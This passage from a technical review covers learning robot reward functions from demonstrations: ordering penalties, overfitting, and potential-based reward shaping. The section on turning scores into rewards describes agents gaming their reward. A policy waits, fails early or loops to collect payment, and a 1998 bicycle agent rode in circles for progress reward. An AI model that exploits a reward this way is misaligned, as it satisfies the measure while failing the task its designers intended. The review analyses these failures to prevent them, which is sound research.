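which is positive if $v$ comes later and negative if it comes earlier. In a recording of 100 frames, the label for two adjacent frames is about 0.01, and the label from the first frame to the last is 1.

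The justification comes from the undiscounted scheme with a reward of −1 per step, where value is minus the number of steps left. On an optimal recording, the difference in value between two frames is then exactly the time between them. The label is that difference divided by the length of the recording. If the expert hesitates, the recording isn't optimal and the equality no longer holds.

Training goes through four steps:

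1. The method draws a gap $\Delta$ between two frames with probability proportional to $1/\Delta$. With 100 frames, about 19% of the pairs are adjacent and 57% are at most ten frames apart. Uniform sampling over all pairs would give 2% and 19%. The extra weight on short gaps matters because the reward later comes from adjacent frames.
2. It presents the pair in forward or backward order and computes the label. Backward pairs stand in for behaviour that undoes progress, which the expert videos don't contain.
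3. It converts the label into a distribution over 20 bins that cover the range from −1 to 1. All the probability goes to the two bins nearest the label, a scheme called two-hot encoding.
4. The network predicts this distribution from the two images, and training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k$, where $y_k$ is the target probability of bin $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction.

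The bins are about ten times as wide as the label for two adjacent frames, so the two-hot encoding has to represent such small differences by how it splits probability between neighbouring bins. A label of 0.01 puts about 60% of the probability on the bin just above zero and 40% on the one just below, and a single step backwards reverses the percentages. The network has to learn this modest shift from two nearly identical images.

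### How the losses differ

| Loss | What it fixes | Effect of the demonstrator's speed | States outside the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Order of neighbouring steps; a positive margin adds a minimum fall | With a positive margin, a longer recording needs a larger total fall | No constraint from the hinge; the maximum-entropy loss around it raises the cost of rollouts |
| Frame ranking | Order of any two frames | Labels stay the same; slow stretches supply more pairs | No constraint |
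| Fraction elapsed | Order, spacing and a scale from 0 to 1 | A uniform change of speed cancels out; an uneven pace changes the labels | No constraint |
| Frame distance | Order, spacing and a scale from −1 to 1 | As for fraction elapsed | Only indirect, through backward pairs of expert frames |

The effect of speed on the hinge depends on the margin. A robot that records 20 steps per second produces 100 states in a five-second demonstration and 200 in a ten-second one along the same path. With a margin of 1, the cost has to fall by at least 99 in the fast demonstration and 199 in the slow one. The hinge sets only a minimum, so a cost that satisfies the slow demonstration also satisfies the fast one, where it falls by about 2 per step. The slowest demonstration therefore sets the scale of the cost. That scale matters in the maximum-entropy model, where larger differences in cost mean larger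 differences in probability. The cost network of Finn and colleagues also can't produce negative values, so a cost that falls by 199 has to start at 199 or more.

A zero margin removes this dependence, but the smoothness term introduces another. It favours a cost that changes at a constant rate, and a cost that falls by the same amount at every step is a linear function of elapsed time. Giving the smoothness term more weight therefore brings the 2016 method closer to the models that predict time.

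Yang and colleagues describe their ranking score as independent of the time needed to reach a state. This is true of the labels, since frames come in the same order whether a recording is fast or slow. But a long pause produces many frames, so it takes up a large share of the training pairs, and almost all of those pairs are uninformative.

Models that predict time are more sensitive to differences in pace than models trained by ranking. Suppose a careful expert closes the gripper on the door handle 60% of the way through the recording, and a quick one does so after 30%. The same state then has the labels 0.6 and 0.3, and a network trained with squared error settles near 0.45, which is wrong for both. A ranking loss avoids this conflict because both experts close the gripper after reaching for the handle and before pulling.

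The losses also behave differently when the same view recurs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot whose hand looks the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps before the goal, and when it withdraws, one step before the goal. A model given single frames predicts the average for that view, 2.5 steps. A ranking model receives contradictory labels for the two frames in between, which come after one visit and before the other, so it tends to give all four frames similar scores. The strict hinge can't reach zero, because the cost has to return to its starting value over the three steps between the visits. The lowest possible penalty over those steps is 3, which a flat cost achieves. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames, which would help with any of these losses if the history is long enough to tell the two visits apart.

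For states outside the demonstrations, the methods differ mainly in what they combine with the ordering loss. Guided Cost Learning refits the cost against the policy's rollouts, which can correct errors that the hinge does not. Yang and colleagues add a classifier to keep the policy near the demonstrations, because a ranking score may be too high in states the expert never visited. TimeRewarder's backward pairs teach the network that a closing door is a loss of progress, but every frame in those pairs comes from a success, and a real failure can look quite different from a success played backwards.

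Some evidence suggests that spacing adds useful information to order. Liu and colleagues, who developed TimeRewarder, trained policies on ten simulated manipulation tasks with 100 expert videos for each. They report that TimeRewarder beat every method they compared it with, including Rank2Reward, on nine of the tasks, in both success rate and the amount of practice needed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing, because the systems differ in how they turn the score into a reward as well as in the loss. It also did not include the 2016 hinge.

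## Setting the weight and margin, and the effect on overfitting

To use the hinge, a designer has to choose the scale of the learned cost, the margin, the weight, the distance between the steps it compares, and whether to add the smoothness term. Finn and colleagues don't report their weights, so a designer can't copy tested values from their paper. The settings also depend on one another. The scale has to be set first, because it determines how much effect a given margin or weight has.

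### Scale and margin

In the maximum-entropy model, probability falls exponentially with cost, so the margin also affects how probable the model makes different rollouts. With a strict margin of 1, the cost has to fall by at least 99 over a demonstration of 100 steps. Suppose a rollout waits for one step at the start, then follows the same path as the demonstration and stops one step short of the end. It passes through the first state twice and never reaches the last, so, leaving motor torque aside, its extra cost is exactly the total fall in cost along the demonstration. If that fall is 99, the model makes the rollout about $10^{43}$ times less probable than the demonstration, even though the wait lasts only a twentieth of a second at the 20 steps per second of the 2016 experiments.

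| Margin | Minimum fall over 100 steps | Least factor by which a one-step wait lowers the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | $10^{43}$ |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.95 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Differences of this size also damage the fitting. The estimate of $Z$ weights each sample partly by $\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$, so when sample costs differ by dozens, the lowest-cost sample gets nearly all the weight. A gradient step then raises the cost of that one trajectory and barely affects the others in the batch. The trajectory may well be a demonstration, because the sample pool needs to include the demonstrations when batches are small.

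Scale and margin trade off exactly. If $\Delta$ is the change in cost over one step and the network multiplies all its costs by $k$, the hinge becomes

$$\left[\max(0,\; k\Delta + m)\right]^2 = k^2\left[\max(0,\; \Delta + m/k)\right]^2.$$

If a network's costs are ten times as large, a margin of 1 acts like a margin of 0.1 on the original costs, and the penalty's weight is in effect 100 times as large. Margin and weight settings from someone else's code carry over only if the costs have the same scale.

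A bounded score limits the margin further. If a score between 0 and 1 must rise equally between consecutive steps of a 100-step demonstration, it can rise by at most 1/99, or about 0.01, each time, so no network can satisfy a larger margin throughout. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a bounded score. Its network estimates how many steps a state is from the states the expert visited, with each step counting for a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. An unsquared hinge penalizes the network when the estimate drops by more than that amount in one step of a rollout. The hinge has a weight of 100, so exceeding the limit by 0.01 adds 1 to the loss. Unlike the monotonicity penalty, it limits the change per step and applies to the policy's own rollouts, but it shows how a small scale calls for a large weight.

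A zero margin is the safest start because it requires only that the cost never rise along a demonstration. A constant cost also meets this requirement, so the rest of the loss has to prevent that solution. A designer who wants a positive margin can first fit the cost without the penalty and measure how far it falls along a typical demonstration. If it falls by 8 over 100 steps, the average drop is about 0.08 per step, and a margin of 0.02 would require a quarter of that.

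### Weight and spacing

Changing the margin means choosing the weight again. Along a 100-step demonstration with a flat cost, the hinge adds 99 to the loss at a margin of 1 and about 0.25 at a margin of 0.05. The loss term is 400 times smaller because it is proportional to the square of the margin, but the gradient, which changes the cost, is proportional to the margin and is only 20 times smaller. It helps to record the size of each term's gradient, because you can't tell much from the raw weight about which term controls the fit.

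The shape of the hinge also affects whether small drops in score remain after training. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses the closest later version of the 2016 penalty. It trains a network to score how well a video matches a written instruction. On successful videos, the loss adds up every drop in score from one frame to the next, without squaring the drops or requiring a margin, and multiplies the sum by a weight. The penalty's gradient with respect to the scores is therefore as large for a tiny drop as for a big one, and a heavy enough weight can remove drops altogether. With a squared hinge, the gradient shrinks as the drop does, so small drops usually remain.

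At 20 steps per second, two neighbouring states may differ more through sensor noise than through progress. Comparing each step with the one ten steps later gives the robot half a second to move further through the task. With a margin of 1 per comparison, the cost then has to fall by 9 between step 1 and step 91, whereas comparing neighbouring steps would require a fall of 90. Short stalls also become harmless if the robot makes up for them within the half second. But this fixed spacing can't detect a wobble in the cost that repeats every ten steps. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing pairs from anywhere in a recording. A hinge can also use such pairs if its margin grows with the distance between the two steps.

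### The 2016 ablation

Finn and colleagues ran an ablation, removing each of their two penalties in turn to see what it contributed. They used two simulated tasks, one in which a three-link arm reached for a target among obstacles and one in which a seven-joint arm inserted a peg into a hole 10 cm deep. The comparison covers four settings, apparently the two tasks with two starting controllers each, one random and one fitted to the demonstrations. They reported the distance to the target, averaged over four runs from four different initial conditions.

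The monotonicity penalty reduced the distance in three of the four settings. The smoothness term reduced it in all four, and the robot failed to insert the peg without that term.

The ablation only weakly supports the monotonicity penalty. A penalty with no effect would come out ahead in at least three of four independent settings about 31% of the time, and in all four about 6% of the time. The ablation also kept the smoothness term whenever it removed the monotonicity penalty, so it measures what the penalty adds to an already smooth cost. The sign of the margin is unconfirmed, which weakens the evidence further.

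The demonstrations suited the penalty unusually well because they came from a controller trained on a known cost based on distance to the goal, so steady progress was almost guaranteed. Recordings of people contain hesitation and slips, which this test did not include.

Distance to the target doesn't measure overfitting either. The algorithm refits the cost on rollouts from the test condition while it trains the policy, so a shorter distance could mean that the cost generalises better, or only that the policy can improve against it more easily. Finn and colleagues give both as reasons for the smoothness term. Distinguishing between the two would require freezing the cost and using it to score demonstrations from new starting positions.

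The hinge could still plausibly reduce overfitting. The maximum-entropy loss uses only the total cost of each demonstration, so twenty demonstrations supply twenty totals. If each demonstration has 100 steps, the hinge also constrains 1,980 pairs of neighbouring steps. Much of the information in these pairs is redundant, but constraining them rules out many of the erratic costs that a network with 16,000 parameters could otherwise fit.

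If a designer can use only one of the two terms, the ablation results support choosing the smoothness term. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that a cost function sometimes needs sharp changes in slope, but slowly changing ones were adequate in all their experiments.

### What the robot results add

The real-robot experiments always used both penalties, so they can't separate the effect of one from the other. They do test whether a cost learned with both can train a policy for a new instance of the task.

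| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained while the cost was being learned | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring figures are the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. Reusing the finished cost therefore reduced the average from about 13 almonds to 5. Finn and colleagues conclude that the learned costs for complex motions tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. They suggest that training on the new instance reduces overfitting by adding information about how the task varies.

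The inputs probably explain part of the difference between the tasks. For the plate, the cost network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so its inputs for a new slot were much like those for an old one. For pouring, it had to locate the cup from camera features, and the demonstrations covered cup positions within a 28 by 13 cm area. A monotonicity penalty cannot provide the goal position when the inputs lack it. When Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, they found the problem too underdetermined for this to work.

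Relative entropy IRL is an earlier method that learns from a fixed set of samples. In these experiments it also had a neural network cost and both penalties, but it got only 0% and 10%, so the penalties alone were not enough. Guided cost learning also had fresh rollouts from an improving policy, which are the more likely source of its advantage.

### Other ways to limit overfitting

The oldest remedy for overfitting is to penalise large network parameters. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) tested this in a small grid world where three groups of experts, very unequal in size, took different routes to the same corner. With or without the penalty, training overfitted the reward to these routes and only partly recovered a meaningful one.

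A spectral norm penalty limits how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes. In a second grid world, five groups of experts all moved from left to right. The spectral penalty produced a simpler reward, but lost the left-to-right rise shared by all the experts. A monotonicity penalty is designed to encourage that kind of rise, but Ovinnikov and colleagues did not test one.

Their own method keeps the groups of demonstrations separate. Let $L_e$ be the loss on group $e$, and let $w$ be a number that multiplies the reward. The penalty for that group is

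$$\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\,r)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

which is zero when making the reward $r$ slightly larger or smaller would not improve the fit to the group. A feature that fits only one group's habits tends to fail this test in the others. In both grid worlds, the method recovered a reward that reflected the experts' common goal.

They then tested transfer on simulated walking robots. They learned a reward from ten expert trajectories, changed the robot's physics, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The table shows the true return after a change in body mass. The rewards come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains the reward as part of a discriminator. The middle column shows results with a Lipschitz penalty, which also limits how sharply the reward can change.

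| Robot | No penalty | Lipschitz penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across three learning algorithms and five robots, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 cases, but the spread between runs was often as large as the gaps between methods. Ovinnikov and colleagues picked the weights separately for each robot, and tried more weights for their own penalty than for the Lipschitz one. They say the method's main limitation is that the weight depends strongly on the data and environment.

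The invariance penalty had no significant effect when policies were evaluated in the original environment, and helped only after the physics changed. A designer who tests a regulariser only under the conditions in the demonstrations may therefore miss its effect on overfitting, or conclude that the regulariser isn't needed.

Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, limit the size of the reward. Their method learns values and works out the reward they imply, roughly the value now minus the discounted value at the next step. It then penalises the squared distance between that reward and a target. Expert data and policy data have separate targets, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_\pi$, which move during training. With a regularisation weight $c$, the best reward stays between

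$$\min(\lambda_E, \lambda_\pi) - \frac{1}{2c} \quad\text{and}\quad \max(\lambda_E, \lambda_\pi) + \frac{1}{2c}.$$

The targets start at 10 and 5, and $c$ is 0.1 on most tasks, which gives an initial range of 0 to 15. If a reward confined to that range had to rise by the margin at each of 100 steps, the margin could be at most 0.15.

With three or ten demonstrations, RIZE was the only method in its comparison to solve the Humanoid task. But Karimi and Ebadzadeh measured how well the policy imitated the expert and did not reuse the reward on a changed task. Their results support the claim that RIZE learns more stably from few demonstrations, but don't show whether its reward generalises better.

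Some papers use "regularised" to describe the policy rather than the reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) regularises the policy, which prevents a constant reward from explaining the expert's behaviour but does not force the reward to rise along demonstrations.

### Later tests of an ordering term

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to report how a learned reward changes when only its monotonicity or ranking term is added or removed. The closest results concern other mechanisms.

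*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) trains language-model agents and gives failed attempts partial credit for resembling a successful attempt at the same task. A match earns credit only if it lies further along the successful attempt than any match already credited, which stops an agent from collecting credit twice for the same stage. Removing only this rule lowered overall success by 3.6 points, to 90.1%. The rule affects how training awards a score, not how the score is fitted.

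Liu and Zhang's reward has two parts. One recognises expert behaviour across related tasks, and the other rewards the policy for getting closer to states the expert visited. Each part helped on its own, and the combination did best. Adding the second part to GAIL, an older adversarial imitation method, improved results on three of five tasks.

The comparison also includes the 2021 goal-proximity method, which learns progress along expert trajectories. It succeeded 96% of the time in a maze with a fixed goal and layout. On the other eight tasks, where conditions such as object positions varied, it averaged about 9%, while the new method averaged about 80%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of relying on order.

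Alakuijala and colleagues report that policies trained with their video scorer had a success rate of 78% on 25 simulated tasks, compared with 58% for policies rewarded only for completing the task. The scorer also learns to match videos with their descriptions, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Tuning on held-out demonstrations

There is little published guidance, so the designer has to tune the weight and margin on the task itself. The procedure suggested below is based on the evidence above, but no study has tested it as a whole.

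1. Hold out whole instances of the task. In the plate experiment, with twenty demonstrations over nine rack positions, this could mean setting aside every recording from two positions. Holding out random steps would put nearly identical states on both sides of the split.
2. Collect failures on the same instances. Alakuijala and colleagues made theirs cheaply in simulation by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. They used the failures as negative examples and left them out of the ranking term.
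3. Fit the cost without either penalty. Record its total fall along demonstrations, the share of steps on which it rises, and the maximum-entropy loss on the held-out instances, using the same set of rollouts for every later comparison.
4. Choose the spacing and a zero or small margin, then try weights that differ by factors of ten. Keep the lightest weight that removes most rises on held-out demonstrations without worsening the held-out loss or the separation from failures.
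5. Tune the smoothness weight in the same way. Then compare four fits, with neither penalty, each one alone, and both, over several random seeds. This supplies the isolated comparison that is missing from the literature.
6. Freeze the best costs and train a new policy on each held-out instance, as in the last column of the robot results.

The final check needs to be run on instances that were not used to choose the weights. Settings may carry over between similar tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues chose theirs on one robot benchmark and found that they also worked on another. When demonstrations are scarce, it is therefore reasonable to tune on a related task.

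If the weight is too low, the cost rises about as often along training demonstrations as it did without the penalty. If the rises disappear on training demonstrations but remain on held-out instances, the network has overfitted the ordering. Raising the weight is then unlikely to help, and the designer needs more varied demonstrations or inputs that describe the goal better.

The effect of too much weight depends on the margin. With a zero margin, the cost flattens and falls less overall as the weight grows. If the margin is positive, the cost approaches a straight line in time, particularly if the smoothness weight is also high, and may then fall as steadily along failures as along successes.

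Checking whether the reward ranks the frames of successful recordings in order can't detect this last problem, because a step counter also has a perfect rank correlation with time. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) includes a useful baseline that gives step $t$ of any trajectory of length $T$ the reward $t/T$, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the learned reward is no better than this baseline at separating held-out successes from failures of the same length, the designer should lower the weight or the margin and fit again.

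## Turning a rising score into a reward for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives the policy a reward at every step and trains it to maximise their sum. A designer can turn a score that ranks states correctly on held-out demonstrations into these rewards in several ways. Different methods can favour opposite behaviour, even when the score measures progress perfectly.

### The same score under different payments

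Suppose a robot has to put a plate in a rack. Its score starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per step to 1.0 at step 10, when the episode ends in success. Episodes last at most 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The table gives the total reward for finishing and for three ways of not finishing. The robot can hold the plate just above the slot, at a score of 0.9, until time runs out. It can drop the plate after one step, which ends the episode in failure at a score of 0.1. Or it can raise its score to 0.4 and then alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 at every step.

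| Reward per step | Finish | Wait at 0.9 | Drop the plate | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 5.5 | 86.4 | 0.1 | 49.0 |
| Logarithm of the score | −7.9 | −17.5 | −2.3 | −74.5 |
| Change in the score | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Change in the score, negative changes set to zero | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

If the reward is the score itself, waiting earns 4.5 over the first nine steps and 0.9 for each of the remaining 91, a total of 86.4. Finishing without waiting earns 5.5, so the best policy never puts the plate down. With a discount of 0.99, waiting still earns 53.5 and finishing 5.2. Without the discount, a bonus for success would have to exceed 80.9 to make finishing better, and a longer time limit would require a larger bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings.

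The problem arises because the episode ends early. If every episode lasted 100 steps and the plate stayed in the rack, a robot that arrived at step 10 would collect 1.0 for each of the 90 steps that followed. Its total of 95.5 would exceed the 86.4 for waiting. The controllers in *Guided Cost Learning* ran for a fixed number of steps, so summing the learned cost did not create this incentive to wait.

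The logarithm has the opposite fault. Yang and colleagues derive it by seeking a policy that maximises the probability of progress at every state it visits, which makes the reward $\log p(s)$ for a progress score $p(s)$. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, so every extra step lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Waiting no longer increases the total, but dropping the plate at once gives −2.3, while doing the task properly gives −7.9. Unless failure carries a penalty of more than 5.6, the best policy is to fail quickly. Again, the incentive disappears if every episode has the same length.

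This happens because the reward is negative, and taking the logarithm is only one way to make it negative. Subtracting 1 from the plain score at each step gives totals of −4.5 for finishing, −13.6 for waiting and −0.9 for dropping the plate. Adding a constant to every reward changes the total by that constant times the length of the episode. This leaves the ranking of behaviors unchanged when all episodes are equally long, but can reverse it when they are not. Code that shifts rewards to an average of zero can have the same effect.

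Rewarding the change in score at each step avoids both faults. The changes add up to the last score minus the first, so a swing that earns 0.2 on the way up loses it on the way down. Finishing earns the most, but only 0.1 more than waiting, because the last step adds only 0.1.

A designer might set the negative changes to zero so that the policy isn't punished for mistakes while it explores. The robot then gains 0.2 from each swing and loses nothing when the score falls back. It collects 0.4 on the way to the loop and 9.6 from 48 swings, for a total of 10, which is ten times the reward for finishing. Even at the demonstration's pace of 0.1 per step, where a full swing takes four steps, the total is 5.2. The same thing happened in a 1998 experiment, where an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the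 reward over and over.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such "bugs" to the form of the extra reward and gave a form that avoids them. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for states, called a potential, and let $\gamma$ be the discount that the learner uses. Potential-based shaping keeps the original task reward and adds

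$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Each score along the way enters the discounted return twice. It is added when the robot arrives in a state and subtracted when the robot leaves it, with the same discount factor both times. Over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

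The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if the end term vanishes, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The policy that was best under the task reward therefore remains best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the ranking of all other policies stays the same too.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other reward for transitions may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Clipped changes are therefore not wrong in every task. For example, they are identical to plain changes in an environment where the score can never fall.

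If the reward is the plain change $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ but the learner discounts future rewards, a rise in the score followed by an equal fall earns a small net reward, because the gain comes a step before the loss and is discounted less. With the discount included in the formula, a two-step swing that starts and ends at 0.4 loses exactly as much total discounted reward as standing still at 0.4 for two steps. A single step of the swing can still earn a positive reward, so a positive reward on one step doesn't mean the behaviour is worth repeating.

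Since shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, its benefit must come from faster learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that estimate the return of each action, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates come from the potential. A good score therefore speeds up learning by making the initial estimates more accurate, but a bad score adds errors that the learner has to correct.

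Potential-based shaping suits a score trained to rise along demonstrations, because such a score resembles a value. If the potential equals the optimal value, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. The learner can then judge an action without waiting for the episode to end.

### Conditions at the end of an episode

The original guarantee covers tasks that continue forever and tasks that end in a fixed absorbing state with potential zero. Robot training usually consists of finite episodes, which can end in states with any score. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that shaping can then change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on the final state, which the robot's actions affect.

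In the plate example, suppose the task reward is 1 for success and the designer uses twice the score as the potential to strengthen the shaping. If the potential is zero after success but keeps its value when time runs out, finishing earns a total of 1, while waiting at a score of 0.9 until time runs out earns 1.8. The policy therefore learns to wait, even though the formula looks correct at every step.

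The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the last state of every episode, whether the robot succeeded, failed or ran out of time. The last step then subtracts whatever shaping reward the robot has collected. Without the doubling, a robot that moves from 0.9 to success receives 0.1 on that step (the task reward of 1 minus 0.9), and one that is still at 0.9 when time runs out receives −0.9. The total reward for the episode is 1 if the robot finishes and 0 if it waits, drops the plate or swings.

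Some learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the return that would have followed. The potential of the last state then has to stay in the formula too. Code that keeps only one of these two terms brings back an error at the end of the episode.

Setting the final potential to zero gives all runs that miss the goal the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* notes for a task whose only reward is for reaching the goal. A learner that compares runs only by their total reward therefore gets no help from shaping until one of them succeeds, but a learner that updates its estimates at every step can still use the intermediate rewards. The 2023 paper keeps potentials at the end of an episode and so gives up the guarantee.

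The guarantee also needs a task reward. With no reward for success and a final potential of zero, every policy in the example would earn zero. A designer who has only a learned score has to keep the final score in the sum, so the task becomes ending with as high a score as possible.

Finally, the classical guarantee requires the score to stay fixed while the policy trains, because it covers only potentials that do not change over time (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). If the designer refits the score between two steps, the amount subtracted on leaving a state may differ from the amount added on arrival, and in that case the terms no longer cancel. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that depend on time. Their version still requires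 the two amounts to match, so freezing the model is simpler. *Guided Cost Learning* refits its cost after every round but does not use the shaping formula, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Shaping with a learned progress score

*Event2Reward*, published in October 2026, applies potential-based shaping to a robot progress model. The model returns a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1 from the instruction, the first image of the episode, the five latest images and, where available, an image of the goal. Its training data include labelled setbacks so that the score can fall as well as rise. During policy training the model stays frozen, and the reward is

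$$\tilde r_t = e_t + \beta\,(\gamma\,p_{t+1} - p_t),$$

where the task reward $e_t$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\beta$ is 1.

In simulation, the policy chooses up to five steps at a time, and the reward covers the whole block of $k$ steps:

$$\tilde R_t = E_t + \beta\,\bigl((1-d_t)\,\gamma^k p_{t+k} - p_t\bigr).$$

Here $E_t$ is the task reward from the block, and $d_t$ is 1 if the episode ends within the block and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-d_t$ removes the final score whether the episode ends in success or a time-out. The learner also drops its estimate of later rewards in both cases. With the discount of 0.998 used in most of the simulations, holding the score at 0.9 for one block lowers the reward by about 0.009, and letting it fall from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the reward by about 0.2.

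The simulated tests used 40 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household-style manipulation. Each run started from a pretrained robot policy fine-tuned on one demonstration per task, and trained a small second policy to correct the first policy's actions. The comparison included a reward for success only and two other progress models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten tasks per group and five runs per task. These are the rates after 200,000 steps of practice for the first three groups and 1.2 million for LIBERO-10.

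| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

Event2Reward scored 18.2 points higher on average than the success-only reward. The other two models did worse than the success-only reward on the Spatial and Goal tasks, although they used the same shaping formula. A guarantee about the best possible policy therefore doesn't rule out slower learning within a fixed amount of practice. Wiewiora's result suggests that this happens because a misleading score gives the learner wrong initial estimates, though his proof doesn't cover the neural networks used here.

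The gain is consistent with faster learning. On the Goal tasks, Event2Reward first reached 60% average success after about 133,000 steps, and the success-only reward did so after about 162,000. On the Spatial tasks, no method reached 50% within the budget.

On real robots, each policy trained for 30 minutes, including time for resets and computing rewards, and then ran 20 test episodes without help. Each combination of task and reward had three runs.

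| Tasks | Success only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Stacking bowls, pressing buttons and plating vegetables | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

In a separate trial on the plug task, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after about 45 minutes with the success-only reward. Each time comes from a single run.

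These experiments show that shaping with a good progress score can speed up learning. No run used the score itself, its logarithm or its clipped changes as the reward, so the experiments don't show that shaping works better than these alternatives. The argument against them is based on the arithmetic above.

The scale of the score matters even under the shaping formula. One training variant in *Event2Reward* put setbacks in the right order more often than any other, but all its scores lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. With $\beta$ at 1, the shaping term was tiny compared with the success reward of 1. Success averaged 8.3% over training, compared with 14.9% for the success-only reward, with a spread of about 8 points in each case. A designer should therefore check how much the score rises over a successful episode before choosing $\beta$.

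### Paying only for new progress

Another way to stop loops is to reward only increases over the highest score so far. In the plate example, a robot that swings between 0.4 and 0.6 earns 0.6 in total, however long it continues, while finishing still earns 1.0. But losing progress isn't penalized, so a robot that reaches 0.9 and then drops the plate keeps its 0.9. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, one-time milestone bonuses similarly can't accumulate but can still change which trajectories the policy prefers.

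*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (SCPO, June 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. An agent attempts the same task eight times, and the longest successful attempt serves as the reference. A second, frozen language model compares each step of a failed attempt with the reference steps and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. A step earns credit only if it has a similarity of at least 0.6 to a reference step that comes after all those already credited for that attempt, and the credit increases with the similarity.

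SCPO adds the credit only to the step-by-step returns of failed attempts and compares whole attempts only by their true outcome, so the credit can't make a failed attempt count as a success. This rule limits the damage from a wrong match, but the paper calls it a structural property of the matching and "not a policy-improvement guarantee".

The ablation used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the rule against repeated credit lowered overall success by 3.6 points, to 90.1%. This could be chance, since the spread over three runs was 4.1 points with the rule and 1.6 without it. The results by task type are more informative, though also noisy. Success fell from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks with two objects to place, and from 88.6% to 66.5% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. It rose to 100% on two easier types.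 Repeated credit should do the most harm in long tasks, where a failing agent has more chances to revisit the same stage.

SCPO's default rule for rewarding new progress mainly limits repeated rewards and only loosely tracks progress over time. It processes the steps of a failed attempt in an order that the training software produces for efficiency, rather than the order in which they happened. A late step can therefore get credit for an early position in the reference. Processing the steps in their true order gave 90.4%, slightly above the version without the rule.

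A monotonicity penalty affects the score itself, whereas SCPO's rule only determines which scores earn a reward. In the plate example, a reward that satisfies the penalty perfectly can still give 86.4 for waiting. A rule against repeated rewards can also work with a score trained without the penalty. The 3.6 points are therefore not evidence for or against the penalty.

### Choosing a form

Before training, the designer can repeat the calculation in the first table with the task's own time limit and discount. This requires only four short score sequences, for finishing, waiting, failing early and looping, and can be done without a robot. If finishing does not have the highest total by a clear margin, a capable policy will probably learn to do something else.

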